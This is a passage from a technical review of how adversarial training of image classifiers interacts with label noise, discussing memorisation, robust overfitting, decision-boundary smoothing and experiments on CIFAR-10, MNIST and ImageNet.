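These results are compatible with those of Paleka and Sanyal, partly because their artificial noise was symmetric, while Wei and colleagues copied the human pattern of confusions between classes. The two components of adversarial risk, natural error and boundary error, also suggest an explanation. If annotators regularly mistake a certain kind of deer for a horse, a network can learn this as a rule and repeat the mistake on new images, which increases natural error. A randomly mislabelled deer follows no rule, so the network has to make an exception for that one image. Such exceptions may have little effect on natural accuracy but bring the boundary closer to many other images. No one appears to have tested this explanation by measuring natural and boundary error separately for the two kinds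 of noise.

### Do people mislabel unusual images?

Paleka and Sanyal offer a different explanation, based on their long-tail example: people make most of their mistakes on unusual images, which have few others near them. They tested this with the memorisation score, which Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define for a training image xᵢ with label yᵢ as

mem(i) = Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training with image i ] − Pr[ h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training without it ]

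The probabilities are over the randomness in training the network h. If 99% of networks trained with a photograph of a cat predict "cat" for it, and 95% of networks trained without it do too, the score is 0.04, because the other cat photographs were enough for the networks to learn its label. If only 15% of the networks trained without it predict "cat", perhaps because the animal is curled up and facing away, the score is 0.84.

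Removing one image at a time and retraining would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each using a random 70% of the training set. Every image was missing from about 1,200 networks, so they could use the same 4,000 networks to estimate the effect of removing each of the 50,000 images.

Paleka and Sanyal compared the average score of all images in each CIFAR-10 class with the average for the images that annotators had mislabelled. The mislabelled images scored higher, which supports the idea that human errors are concentrated in the long tail. However, this evidence depends on scoring the images with their original labels. A wrong label gives even a typical image a high score, because networks that never saw the image would predict its true class.

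Feldman and Zhang found that images with high memorisation scores are a mixture of unusual examples and mislabelled ones, and that memorising the unusual ones is useful. About 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. A single correctly labelled picture of a rare type can teach a network to recognise others like it, but until the network sees those others, the picture may be statistically indistinguishable from a labelling error. If human errors fall mostly among unusual examples, they are mixed in with the images that are most useful for a network to memorise.

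Human errors differ from random ones in the wrong classes people choose, as well as in how unusual the mislabelled images are. In the human labels for CIFAR-100, Li, Fan and colleagues found that 35% of errors named one of the four other fine classes in the correct broad class. The expected share for symmetric noise is about 4% (4 in 99). A wolf labelled "fox" requires a smaller change to the network's predictions than a wolf labelled "bicycle", and this alone might make human noise less harmful. The comparison with symmetric noise changed both the mislabelled images and the wrong classes, so it can't separate their effects.

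### Adversarial training on human labels

All these experiments on human labels used standard training. Research on adversarial training with label noise has used almost entirely artificial errors, and no published study appears to have applied adversarial training to CIFAR-10N or CIFAR-100N.

Chen and colleagues injected symmetric and asymmetric noise into CIFAR-10. *Omnipotent Adversarial Training in the Wild* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) justifies its method by citing the high noise rates of real datasets, such as an estimated 38.5% in the clothing dataset Clothing1M, but its main comparison on CIFAR-10 uses artificial noise at rates of up to 80%. The more recent *rSDNet* (2026) addresses label noise and adversarial attacks together, and its label-noise experiments on CIFAR-10 also use artificial noise (uniform, at rates from 10% to 50%).

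Under adversarial training, human errors could do either less or more damage than random ones. Chen and colleagues found less robust overfitting under asymmetric noise than under symmetric noise. Asymmetric noise more closely resembles human confusions, so human errors may be relatively mild under adversarial training too. But adversarial training requires the same prediction throughout the box around each image. Ambiguous images probably lie close to the decision boundary already, and a wrong label on one of them could push the boundary into the boxes of correctly labelled neighbours. Networks also memorise human errors more easily than random ones, so adversarial training may be less able to resist them.

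Wei and colleagues have published their human labels, so the missing experiment needs no new data. It would compare PGD-AT on three training sets with the same noise rate: one with the human labels, one with artificial labels that have the same transition matrix, and one with symmetric noise. Any difference in results between the first two would come from which images people mislabel, and any difference between the last two would come from which wrong classes people choose.

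## How adversarial training smooths the boundary around mislabelled examples

A network can fit a photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog" by predicting "dog" in a small island around it and "cat" for the surrounding inputs. Standard training evaluates the loss only at the training images themselves, so a tiny island is enough to fit the wrong label. Under adversarial training, the island increases the loss on every correctly labelled cat whose box of allowed perturbations overlaps it. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this the smoothing effect of adversarial training and argue that it is the main reason adversarially trained networks memorise fewer wrong labels.

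### How correctly labelled neighbours shrink an island

Suppose ten photographs of cats lie close together, and one is labelled "dog". If the network starts to fit this label, an island of "dog" predictions forms around that photograph. In the next epoch, PGD searches the box around each of the other nine for the point with the highest loss. Where a box overlaps the island, that point is probably inside the island, because the network gives "cat" a low probability there. The weight update then trains the network to predict "cat" at that point, and the island shrinks.

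Training on the mislabelled photograph enlarges the island instead, because its updates spread the prediction "dog" towards the island's edge and beyond. In each epoch, the updates from the nine other photographs shrink the island.

These updates balance at a definite probability. Take a point that lies in the boxes of k correctly labelled photographs and one mislabelled one, and let p be the probability that the network gives to "cat" there. If "dog" gets the rest, the total cross-entropy at this point is

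−k log p − log(1 − p)

The derivative is zero when k/p = 1/(1 − p), which gives p = k/(k + 1). For k = 9, the total loss reaches its minimum of 3.25 when "cat" has a probability of 0.9. To fit the wrong label at this point, the network would have to give "dog" a probability of at least 0.5, which would make the total loss at least 6.93. Standard training could bring the loss on the same ten photographs arbitrarily close to zero, because they are different inputs and the network can make a separate prediction for each.

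The result depends on k, the number of correctly labelled examples nearby. With k = 1, the two labels tie at 0.5. With k = 0, no nearby example contradicts the wrong label, so the network can fit it as easily as a correct one. Adversarial training should therefore protect least against wrong labels on isolated images. If people mostly mislabel unusual images, as the memorisation scores of human errors suggest, many real errors may be on isolated images.

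### The 2ε rule

A classifier fits an example robustly if it predicts the given label everywhere within ε of it. If two inputs are at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. If one is labelled "cat" and the other "dog", no classifier can fit both robustly, because it would have to predict both classes at that halfway point. If the inputs are more than 2ε apart, no point is within ε of both, so a classifier that predicts the label of the nearer one fits both robustly. Standard training has this conflict only when two identical inputs have different labels.

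Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, extended this rule from predictions to probabilities for data with two classes. They represented the training set as a graph, with a node for each example and a line between two examples if their labels differ and their boxes overlap. For each example, let q be the lowest probability that the classifier gives to its label anywhere in its box. For any two connected examples, their values of q add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of the two labels add up to 1 at any point in both boxes. They also proved that for any values of q between 0 and 1 that satisfy this condition, some classifier achieves them. Finding the lowest possible adversarial cross-entropy on a training set is therefore a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve exactly.

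The graph shows that the calculation for ten photographs holds whenever the mislabelled photograph's box overlaps each of the other nine, even if no point is common to all ten. If the mislabelled photograph has a q of 0.1, none of the other nine can have a q above 0.9, and the lowest total loss is again 3.25. If a second mislabelled photograph overlaps the same nine, the best probability for "cat" falls from 0.9 to 9/11, or about 0.82.

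### Do the boxes overlap for real images?

The boxes around images from different classes hardly ever overlap at the usual budgets. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from every training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table shows the smallest distance in each dataset, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

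| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |

The figures leave out a few defective images. SVHN, for example, contains two copies of the same image with different labels. At least one label is presumably wrong, and no classifier can fit both.

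These distances were measured using the original labels. A cat mislabelled "dog" has a different label from the other cats, which may be closer to it than any real dog is. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that TRADES fitted nearly all the random labels on CIFAR-10, even under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. No training method could have done this if many boxes with different labels had overlapped, which suggests that such overlaps are rare even when labels are wrong. At this budget, the 2ε rule therefore does not prevent a network from fitting wrong labels robustly.

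The 2ε rule also can't explain why PGD-AT failed on the same labels, since the rule applies to every training method. The paper attributes the failure to unstable gradients. PGD-AT fitted the random labels too when training began with the loss on clean images and gradually replaced it with the adversarial loss. PGD-AT's resistance to wrong labels may therefore come partly from difficulties in optimisation.

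If correctly labelled neighbours also make wrong labels harder to fit on photographs, they probably do so through the network's learned features. Two cats can differ by much more than 2ε in their pixels and still have similar internal representations. Training the network to predict "dog" throughout the box around one of them would then also make "dog" more probable for the other. The toy-MNIST experiment showed a similar effect under standard training, where fitting a wrong label changed predictions far outside the ε-ball around the image. In this version of the mechanism, wrong labels are slow and difficult to fit, but not impossible. The 2ε rule does not prove this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

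### What happens to the islands in experiments

Zhu and colleagues first tested the effect on points whose boxes overlap. They placed 23 random points in a square of side 1, gave two of them wrong labels, and trained a small network with ε = 0.08. On average, each point had about two others within 2ε. Standard training produced a small island around each mislabelled point. Adversarial training with one PGD step shrank the islands, and four steps removed them. Each step changes a coordinate by 0.02, so one step covers a quarter of ε and four steps cover all of it. Adversarial training can't remove an island if the attack is too weak to reach it from the neighbouring points.

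For CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They drew 100 random points within the budget of each mislabelled training image and calculated the average entropy of the network's predictions there:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the ten classes

Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class and about 2.3 when it gives all ten the same probability. With both 20% and 40% symmetric noise, entropy was higher under adversarial training than under standard training throughout training. It fell quickly under standard training after epoch 60, when the learning rate dropped for the second time, but stayed high under adversarial training. The same difference appeared when each mislabelled image was moved by one PGD step instead of in random directions.

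High entropy around a mislabelled image means that the network does not confidently predict the wrong label there. It may still not predict the true class, because a network that is undecided between cat and dog also has high entropy. The published curves cover only mislabelled images. Adversarially trained networks are often less confident in general, so some of the difference might also appear around correctly labelled images.

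Training accuracy is better evidence because correct and wrong labels can be compared within the same network. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the network predicted the given label of a clean training image. Under standard training, accuracy on wrong labels lagged at first, rose rapidly after epoch 60 and matched accuracy on correct labels by epoch 100. Under adversarial training, accuracy on wrong labels rose slowly, and a large gap remained at the end. The gap appeared at noise rates from 10% to 40% and in networks of 10 to 34 layers. It was wider on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and narrower on perturbed training images than on clean ones. Wrong labels that the network has barely fitted are also easy to attack, so Zhu and colleagues propose detecting them by counting the PGD steps an attack needs.

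Adversarial training fitted fewer wrong labels under pair-flipping noise, where every mislabelled example of a class gets the same wrong label, than under symmetric noise at the same rate. Overlapping boxes do not explain this result. Where the boxes around many cat images overlap, the loss under 40% pair-flipping noise is lowest when the model assigns the single wrong class a probability of 0.4. Under 40% symmetric noise, the corresponding probability is only about 0.044 for each wrong class. Wrong labels should therefore be easier to fit under pair-flipping noise. For photographs, differences between the features of the two classes may matter more than the number of neighbours with each label.

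The test curves matched the training results. Under standard training, natural accuracy rose and then fell as the network memorised wrong labels, and it fell further at higher noise rates. Under adversarial training, more noise also lowered natural accuracy, but there was no obvious late fall within 100 epochs. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network performed about as well as one trained on clean labels, while on CIFAR-10 the wrong labels still lowered accuracy somewhat. These curves show only natural accuracy, and robust accuracy can still fall steeply late in training, as Chen and colleagues found with 40% noise.

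### Which labels a robust network leaves unfitted

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, then trained one network by standard training and another by adversarial training with ε = 0.3. The standard network fitted every label, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

Only three of the roughly 51,000 images with untouched labels were among the errors, so the network's failure to fit a label was an excellent sign that the label was wrong. But the network fitted about 88% of the wrong labels. Of the 9,000 images given random labels (15% of 60,000), about 8,100 had a wrong label, since one random label in ten is right by chance. The network failed to fit at most 994 of these.

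This is much less resistance than the wide gap Zhu and colleagues found on MNIST would suggest. The two experiments used different networks and training settings, so the share of wrong labels that adversarial training fits probably depends heavily on both.

### The cost to rare examples

The formula k/(k + 1) doesn't depend on which label is correct. If the mislabelled cat among the ten photographs were instead a real dog that looked like the nine cats around it, the loss would still be lowest when the network gave "cat" a probability of 0.9. Adversarial training can therefore fail to fit a rare, correctly labelled example for the same reason it fails to fit a mislabelled one.

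Sanyal and colleagues tested this with self-influence, another name for Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score. The training images that an adversarially trained network misclassified had higher self-influence than the training set as a whole. These images had their original labels, so most were probably unusual rather than mislabelled. Sanyal and colleagues also found pairs of similar training and test images that a standard network classified correctly and an adversarially trained network got wrong. As they increased the perturbation budget in training, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.3% with standard training to 92.8% and then 81.6%.

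Feldman and Zhang measured how much the classification of a test image can depend on a single rare training image. In ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which memorising a training image made networks at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify a test image of the same class correctly. The pairs involved 1,462 test images (2.9% of the test set), of which 1,298 depended strongly on only one training image. Leaving such training images unfitted would lower natural accuracy, but an effect on about 3% of test images is small compared with a fall of nearly 14 points on CIFAR-10. Unfitted rare images probably explain only part of that fall, even allowing for weaker dependencies and differences between the datasets.

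Fitting the rare training images doesn't make a network robust on similar test images either. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran PGD-AT on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. They defined an atypical training image as one with a memorisation score above 0.15, which covers about 40% of the training set. By the end, their networks correctly classified almost all of these images when clean and at least about 80% under attack. Natural accuracy on the corresponding test images rose to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout, probably because robust classification requires more training data than natural classification and each rare type of image has only a few examples.

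Xu and colleagues then examined the effect on typical images. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained only on images with memorisation scores below 0.02 reached 92% natural and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images. Adding all the atypical images to the training set lowered these figures to 85% and 44%, even though the network had far more data. The comparison left out test images that depend strongly on atypical training images, so it could show harm from fitting atypical images but hardly any benefit. Adding the same images under standard training did no harm.

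One example is a photograph of a plate that looks very much like an apple. Its label is correct, but an adversarially trained network that learns to predict "plate" for everything similar to it will misclassify apples, much as if the label were wrong. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) similarly found that adversarial training fits hard examples only by memorising their labels, and that removing them from the training set can improve robustness. Leaving rare examples unfitted reduces natural accuracy but can make the network more robust.

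### Smoother but more complex boundaries

Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training smooths the boundary, and Mądry and colleagues argued that robust classification requires a more complicated boundary than standard classification. These claims are compatible because smoothness describes how slowly the network's scores change as the input moves, while complexity describes the shape of the boundary, such as how many flat pieces it has.

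Yang and colleagues constructed a classifier with both properties. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class, divided by a constant r, and it predicts the class with the lowest score. Moving the input by less than r changes every score by less than 1, so the scores are smooth. If different classes are at least 2r apart, an input has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other, so no perturbation smaller than r can change the prediction. But the boundary runs midway between the classes and follows their shapes, so two interlocking spirals produce a spiral boundary.

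Adversarial training on noisy labels can simplify the decision boundary in some places and complicate it in others. It simplifies the boundary when it removes the island around a mislabelled example, since the closed piece of boundary around that island disappears. But the boundary may need an extra bend to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around a correctly labelled example on the right side.

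Sanyal and colleagues showed these bends on two-dimensional data with no wrong labels. The points lay in separate circles of different sizes, and each circle belonged to one of two classes. Standard training produced a fairly simple boundary that passed close to some circles, while adversarial training produced a more complex boundary that left more space around the test points. Standard training also left more space when each circle was its own class, which matches the benefit of finer labels on CIFAR-100.

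Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, looked for the same bends in image classifiers. Three points in the plane illustrate their method. Two dogs are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a cat is at (0, 0.2). A horizontal line separates the cat from the dogs. If an attacker can move each point by up to 0.3 in any direction, the cat can reach (0, 0), directly between the dogs. Any straight line that puts both dogs on one side also puts this point on that side, so no straight line is robust. The cat is more than 1 away from each dog, so the 2ε rule still allows a robust classifier, but its boundary has to dip between the dogs.

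For CIFAR-10, they took each training image and its 3,072 nearest neighbours from another class, one for each colour value in an image. A flat boundary can normally separate one image from that many others. They then found the weighted average of these neighbours closest to the image. In 132 cases, this average was closer to the image than half the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes. If a classifier labels the neighbours correctly but gives their average the same class as the image, its boundary must bend there.

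They tested 13 published robust networks at these 132 points, along with the same architectures, which they had retrained with standard training. In the four comparisons the paper prints in full, the robust networks kept the original image's class in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the standard networks. The robust networks were usually less confident at these points, which fits the idea that their scores change gradually even where the boundary bends.

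Kienitz and colleagues conclude that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not count the pieces of any network's boundary, and 132 points are a tiny sample of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class. Most of the averages are blurred pictures without a recognisable object, so it is unclear what a good classifier should predict for them. Kienitz and colleagues use this problem to estimate when perturbation makes labels unreliable. The published networks often came from elaborate training recipes, while the retrained copies used only a standard optimiser and the original training images. Some of the difference may therefore come from other parts of those recipes, such as stronger data augmentation.

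## When adversarial training memorises wrong labels anyway

Smoothing slows the memorisation of wrong labels on photographs but does not always prevent it, so the harm depends on how long training lasts. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, twice as long as Zhu and colleagues. With 40% symmetric noise, PGD-AT had lost more than a third of its best robust accuracy by the last epoch.

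### Accuracy at the best and last epochs

The table gives accuracy in percent on clean test labels after training on labels with symmetric noise. The attack is twenty-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Method | Noise rate | Natural, best | Natural, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0% | 86.2 | 85.7 | 51.8 | 44.3 |
| PGD-AT | 20% | 81.8 | 76.9 | 49.9 | 32.2 |
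| PGD-AT | 40% | 77.3 | 69.2 | 48.0 | 29.8 |
| TRADES | 0% | 86.7 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| TRADES | 20% | 81.4 | 74.8 | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| TRADES | 40% | 75.8 | 60.2 | 54.8 | 26.1 |

With 40% noise, the best PGD-AT network is only 3.8 points less robust than the best one trained on correct labels. Training on to epoch 200 lowers its robustness by another 18.2 points. The network trained on correct labels also loses 7.5 points late in training, so the noise more than doubles the drop. The drop is hardly larger at 40% noise than at 20%. Chen and colleagues lowered the starting learning rate at some noise rates to keep training from collapsing, so small differences in results between noise rates mean little.

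When the labels are correct, natural accuracy stays almost level to the end of training. With 40% noise, PGD-AT's natural accuracy peaks 8.9 points lower, then falls by another 8.0 points. Chen and colleagues call this late fall in both natural and robust accuracy "double overfitting". Stopping at the best epoch would prevent most of the loss in robust accuracy but only about half of the loss in natural accuracy.

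Robust accuracy equals natural accuracy minus boundary error, so the table also shows how much of the late fall in robust accuracy comes from natural error and how much from boundary error. The split is approximate because the best natural and best robust accuracy may come from different epochs. With correct labels, boundary error accounts for 7.1 of the 7.5 points that PGD-AT loses. With 40% noise, boundary error grows by about 10 points and natural error by 8, so memorising wrong labels moves the boundary closer to many test images and past many others.

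TRADES falls further than PGD-AT. With 40% noise, it loses 28.7 points of robust accuracy after its best epoch and ends below PGD-AT on both measures. Chen and colleagues also tested MART, a variant that puts more weight on examples whose labels the network assigns a low probability. In noisy data, many of these examples are mislabelled. With 40% noise, MART fell from 45.8% to 22.9% robust accuracy and from 75.0% to 54.5% natural accuracy.

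The exact figures for TRADES are doubtful. With correct labels and the same architecture, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports a best robust accuracy of 53.3% for TRADES, averaged over three runs. Chen and colleagues report 60.0%, even though their attack had twice as many steps. For PGD-AT, the two papers' figures differ by at most a point. The discrepancy for TRADES is much too small to explain the late fall under label noise, but TRADES may not have a large lead at its best epoch.

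Asymmetric noise did less damage than symmetric noise late in training. When Chen and colleagues swapped 40% of the labels within pairs of similar classes, which makes 32% of all labels wrong, PGD-AT's robust accuracy fell from 48.5% to 38.3%. That 10.2-point loss is much smaller than the 17.7-point loss under 20% symmetric noise, even though far more labels were wrong. Learning to label a cat "dog" probably disturbs the network's features less than learning to label it "ship".

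### Robust overfitting with correct labels

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, identified and named robust overfitting. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with the original labels and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept going down.

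This was surprising because in standard training, accuracy on clean test images usually keeps improving even after a network has fitted its whole training set, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could. Rice and colleagues found that under adversarial training, robust accuracy fell late in training on every dataset they tried. It fell from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

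TRADES also fell, from 55.9% to 49.4%. Its published result of 56.6% came from an early epoch, and PGD-AT did just as well when Rice and colleagues stopped it early. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all of newer methods' gains over PGD-AT.

To allow longer training, they also tried penalties on large weights, networks of different sizes, and two kinds of data augmentation, cutout (which blanks out part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels). None did better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images could do slightly better at selected epochs, but the results varied widely from epoch to epoch.

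Robust overfitting can therefore occur even at a low noise rate. Wrong labels make it worse and also make natural accuracy fall late in training, which hardly happens with correct labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, PGD-AT's natural accuracy with the original labels rose from 83.8% at the most robust epoch to 84.9% at the last. A clear late fall in natural accuracy is a sign that many training labels may be wrong.

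### Stopping in time without clean labels

Chen and colleagues used the clean test set to find the best epoch, as Rice and colleagues did in their main comparisons. Anyone who has only mislabelled data could instead hold out part of the training data, including its wrong labels, and stop when robust accuracy on that part starts to fall.

A short calculation suggests that this would work for symmetric noise. Let r be the true robust accuracy, and let w be the share of mislabelled held-out images for which the network predicts the wrong label throughout the box of allowed perturbations. The robust accuracy measured on the held-out labels is then

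(1 − η) · r + η · w

The network does not train on the held-out images, so it can match their random wrong labels only by chance. With nine wrong classes, w is at most a ninth of the natural error. For PGD-AT with 40% noise, this bound is 2.5% at the best epoch and 3.4% at the last. The measured robust accuracy would therefore fall from 29–30% to 18–19%. With 1,000 held-out images, the standard error of each accuracy would be at most about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect the fall, though perhaps not to find the exact best epoch.

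Human errors are harder to deal with, because annotators tend to make the same mistakes in the training and held-out labels. A network that learns these mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them on the held-out images, so measured accuracy could keep rising after true accuracy has started to fall. Even a small set of carefully checked labels would help detect this.

The learning-rate schedule can indicate when to stop training without held-out labels. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, so one could stop a few epochs after that cut. They used the original labels, however, and the best epoch may differ with noisy ones. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* reports that, at several noise rates, test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy training set. When Rice and colleagues lowered the learning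 rate gradually instead of in sudden cuts, robust accuracy still fell late in training, and its peak was lower.

### Training on random labels

Completely random labels give the clearest measure of how much a network can memorise, because there is nothing else to learn. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues found that TRADES fits such labels on CIFAR-10, while PGD-AT fails to converge. They found the same difference on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and with two other architectures.

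PGD-AT did not converge on random labels even with much larger networks, different optimisers or a one-step attack. It did fit them at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above. TRADES still fitted them at 16/255.

The TRADES loss allows the network to memorise in two stages. For about the first 25 epochs, accuracy on the clean training images rose while robust training accuracy did not. The network later extended each random label to the surrounding box. Under PGD-AT, the network has to fit each label at the worst point in the box from the start.

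Common forms of regularisation made this memorisation harder. TRADES fitted 99.6% of the random labels under attack without regularisation, but only 69.6% with data augmentation (random crops and flips) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The same regularisation lowered robust training accuracy on true labels only from 99.7% to 97.3%, so it hindered fitting random labels much more than fitting true ones. Dong and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect memorisation, but this holds only for the clean training images, where accuracy on the random labels stayed above 99%.

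Regularisation also helped networks recover from memorising wrong labels once the labels were corrected. Dong and colleagues took networks trained with TRADES on random labels and retrained them on the true ones. With plain gradient descent, the retrained networks ended up less accurate than networks that started from random weights. With augmentation, weight decay and momentum, the difference almost disappeared.

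### Why PGD-AT fails on random labels

Dong and colleagues explain the failure by how abruptly the gradient changes during training. Let L be the loss on the clean image and J the loss at the worst point in its box, both for the same label. Assume that moving the image by a distance d changes the gradient of L with respect to the weights by at most Kd. Then for any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂,

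‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

The proof uses the fact that, for either set of weights, the worst point lies within ε of the clean image, so the gradients of J and L differ by at most εK. Adding this bound for θ₁ and θ₂ gives the extra 2εK.

The extra term does not shrink as θ₁ and θ₂ get closer. If two opposite corners of the box have almost the same loss, a tiny weight update can change which one has the higher loss. The attack then moves to the opposite corner, and the gradient can change abruptly.

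The theorem only limits the size of such jumps and doesn't prove that they occur. It also can't explain why TRADES succeeds, because Dong and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES and can't compare its constant with K. Their measurements are better evidence. When they moved the weights slightly from their starting values, PGD-AT's gradient changed abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and of the clean loss changed more gradually. PGD-AT's gradients for the same image also agreed less from one epoch to the next.

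PGD-AT also fails to converge when 80% of the labels are wrong, even though the correct class is still the most common label. Under symmetric noise, 20% of cat images are labelled "cat" and about 9% carry each of the other labels. To find out why the network could not use this information, Dong and colleagues compared gradients on 100 correctly labelled and 100 mislabelled training images. Under standard training, the correctly labelled images had larger gradients at first, which helped the network learn the true classes. Under PGD-AT, the two groups had gradients of almost the same size, and the unstable gradients from the wrong labels outweighed the useful ones.

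This failure does not protect against label noise, because the network does not learn the correct labels either. PGD-AT does converge at 20% and 40% noise, but then shows the late drops that Chen and colleagues measured.

### Why the distances between images allow memorisation

With the original labels, the closest differently labelled training images in CIFAR-10 are 0.212 apart. At the usual budget, 2ε is 16/255, or about 0.063, so the boxes around these images are far from overlapping. When Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label, the smallest distance between differently labelled images fell to 0.125. This is still about twice 2ε, so a classifier exists that fits all the random labels robustly.

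The random labels also test whether the training set contains very close pairs of images from the same class. Two close cat images cause no conflict under the original labels, but random labelling has a 90% chance of giving them different labels. If CIFAR-10 had even two separate pairs of training images within 2ε of each other, random labelling would have a 99% chance of creating such a conflict in at least one pair.

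These distances fit the results at larger budgets. At 16/255, each box extends exactly half the smallest distance that Yang and colleagues found between differently labelled images, so at most a few boxes should touch, and TRADES still fitted nearly all the random labels. At 32/255, 2ε is 0.251, which is more than the smallest distance even under the original labels, and neither method could reach nearly 100% robust training accuracy with random or true labels. But overlapping boxes probably explain only a small part of this failure, because the average distance from an image to the nearest one of another class is 0.479.

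On SVHN, the closest pair with different random labels was 0.012 apart, well within 2ε, so some boxes must overlap. This may be one reason TRADES converged on SVHN without reaching 100%.

Pixel-space neighbours offer little protection because a mislabelled cat may have no other cat close enough to stop the model from fitting the wrong label. Random labels reduced the average distance to the nearest differently labelled CIFAR-10 image only from 0.479 to 0.476, less than one step on the 255-step colour scale. The distance would have fallen much more if images of the same class were usually much closer together. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) uses the term misalignment for data in which an example lies closer to one from another class than to any from its own.

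### What near-duplicates change

Near-duplicates are the most likely exception. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 for repeated images by comparing a network's features and then checking the closest pairs by eye. They found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set. Most duplicates came from the same photograph but differed in colour, position, scale or other processing. None were exact copies. They did not search for duplicates within the training set, but at the same rate about 1,400 of its 50,000 images would have one.

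Even these pairs are rarely within 2ε of each other. When Yang and colleagues gave random labels to the training and test sets, about 257 of the 286 pairs should have received two different labels. The smallest distance between any test image and a differently labelled training image was still 0.098, so nearly all the duplicates must be at least that far apart. Duplicates can differ by more than 2ε because shifting a photograph by one pixel can change a colour value at a sharp edge by far more than 16 steps.

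Data augmentation can bring such pairs closer. Random crops shift each image by a few pixels, so a crop of one copy may line up with a crop of the other, and their boxes may overlap. If about 3% of training images have duplicates, these overlaps can explain only a small part of the fall from 99.6% to 69.6% in TRADES's ability to fit random labels.

Near-duplicates matter more in a network's learned features. Barz and Denzler trained a standard network that misclassified 5.3% of all test images but none of those with a duplicate in the training set. A network that memorises a training image's wrong label will probably give that label to the image's copy in the test set. With 40% noise, this could affect about 114 test images and lower natural accuracy by 1.1 points. Barz and Denzler mention an earlier estimate that 8% of the test images are duplicates, which would raise the loss to 3.2 points.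 Neither figure explains PGD-AT's late fall of 8.0 points, so most of the lost accuracy must be on images that are not copies of mislabelled ones.

### Why another experiment found less damage

Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious fall in natural accuracy late in adversarial training, even with 40% label noise. Their set-up was very similar to Chen and colleagues', so only a few differences can explain why the results disagree.

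| Setting on CIFAR-10 | Zhu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
| Epochs | 100 | 200 |
| Starting learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, depending on noise |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Augmentation | random crops and flips | random crops and flips |
| Training attack | ten-step PGD, ε = 0.031 | ten-step PGD, ε = 8/255 |
| Main results | natural accuracy curves | natural and robust accuracy, best and last |

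The main regularisation settings are the same, and network size does not seem to be the cause. Zhu and colleagues also trained a much wider network for 120 epochs with weaker weight decay, and adversarial training still reduced the harm from wrong labels.

The learning rate is a more likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues cut it at epochs 30 and 60, which left 70 epochs at 0.01 or below. Chen and colleagues mostly used Rice and colleagues' settings, so they presumably cut the rate at epochs 100 and 150. That would give at least 100 epochs at 0.01 or below, and as many as 200 where they started at 0.01. Low learning rates seem to favour memorisation. Robust overfitting begins after the first cut, and in Zhu and colleagues' standard training runs, the network fitted wrong labels rapidly after the second.

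Some of the disagreement also comes from what each paper measured. Zhu and colleagues compared adversarial training with standard training, where natural accuracy fell much more, and plotted both on a scale from 20% to 100%. A five-point fall, the size Chen and colleagues found for PGD-AT with 20% noise, would be easy to miss on that scale. Robust accuracy falls much further, but Zhu and colleagues plotted it only in an appendix and did not discuss how it changed late in training. Repeating their experiment for 200 epochs and plotting both kinds of accuracy together would show how much of the difference comes from the length of training.

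## What has been proved about training robust classifiers on noisy labels

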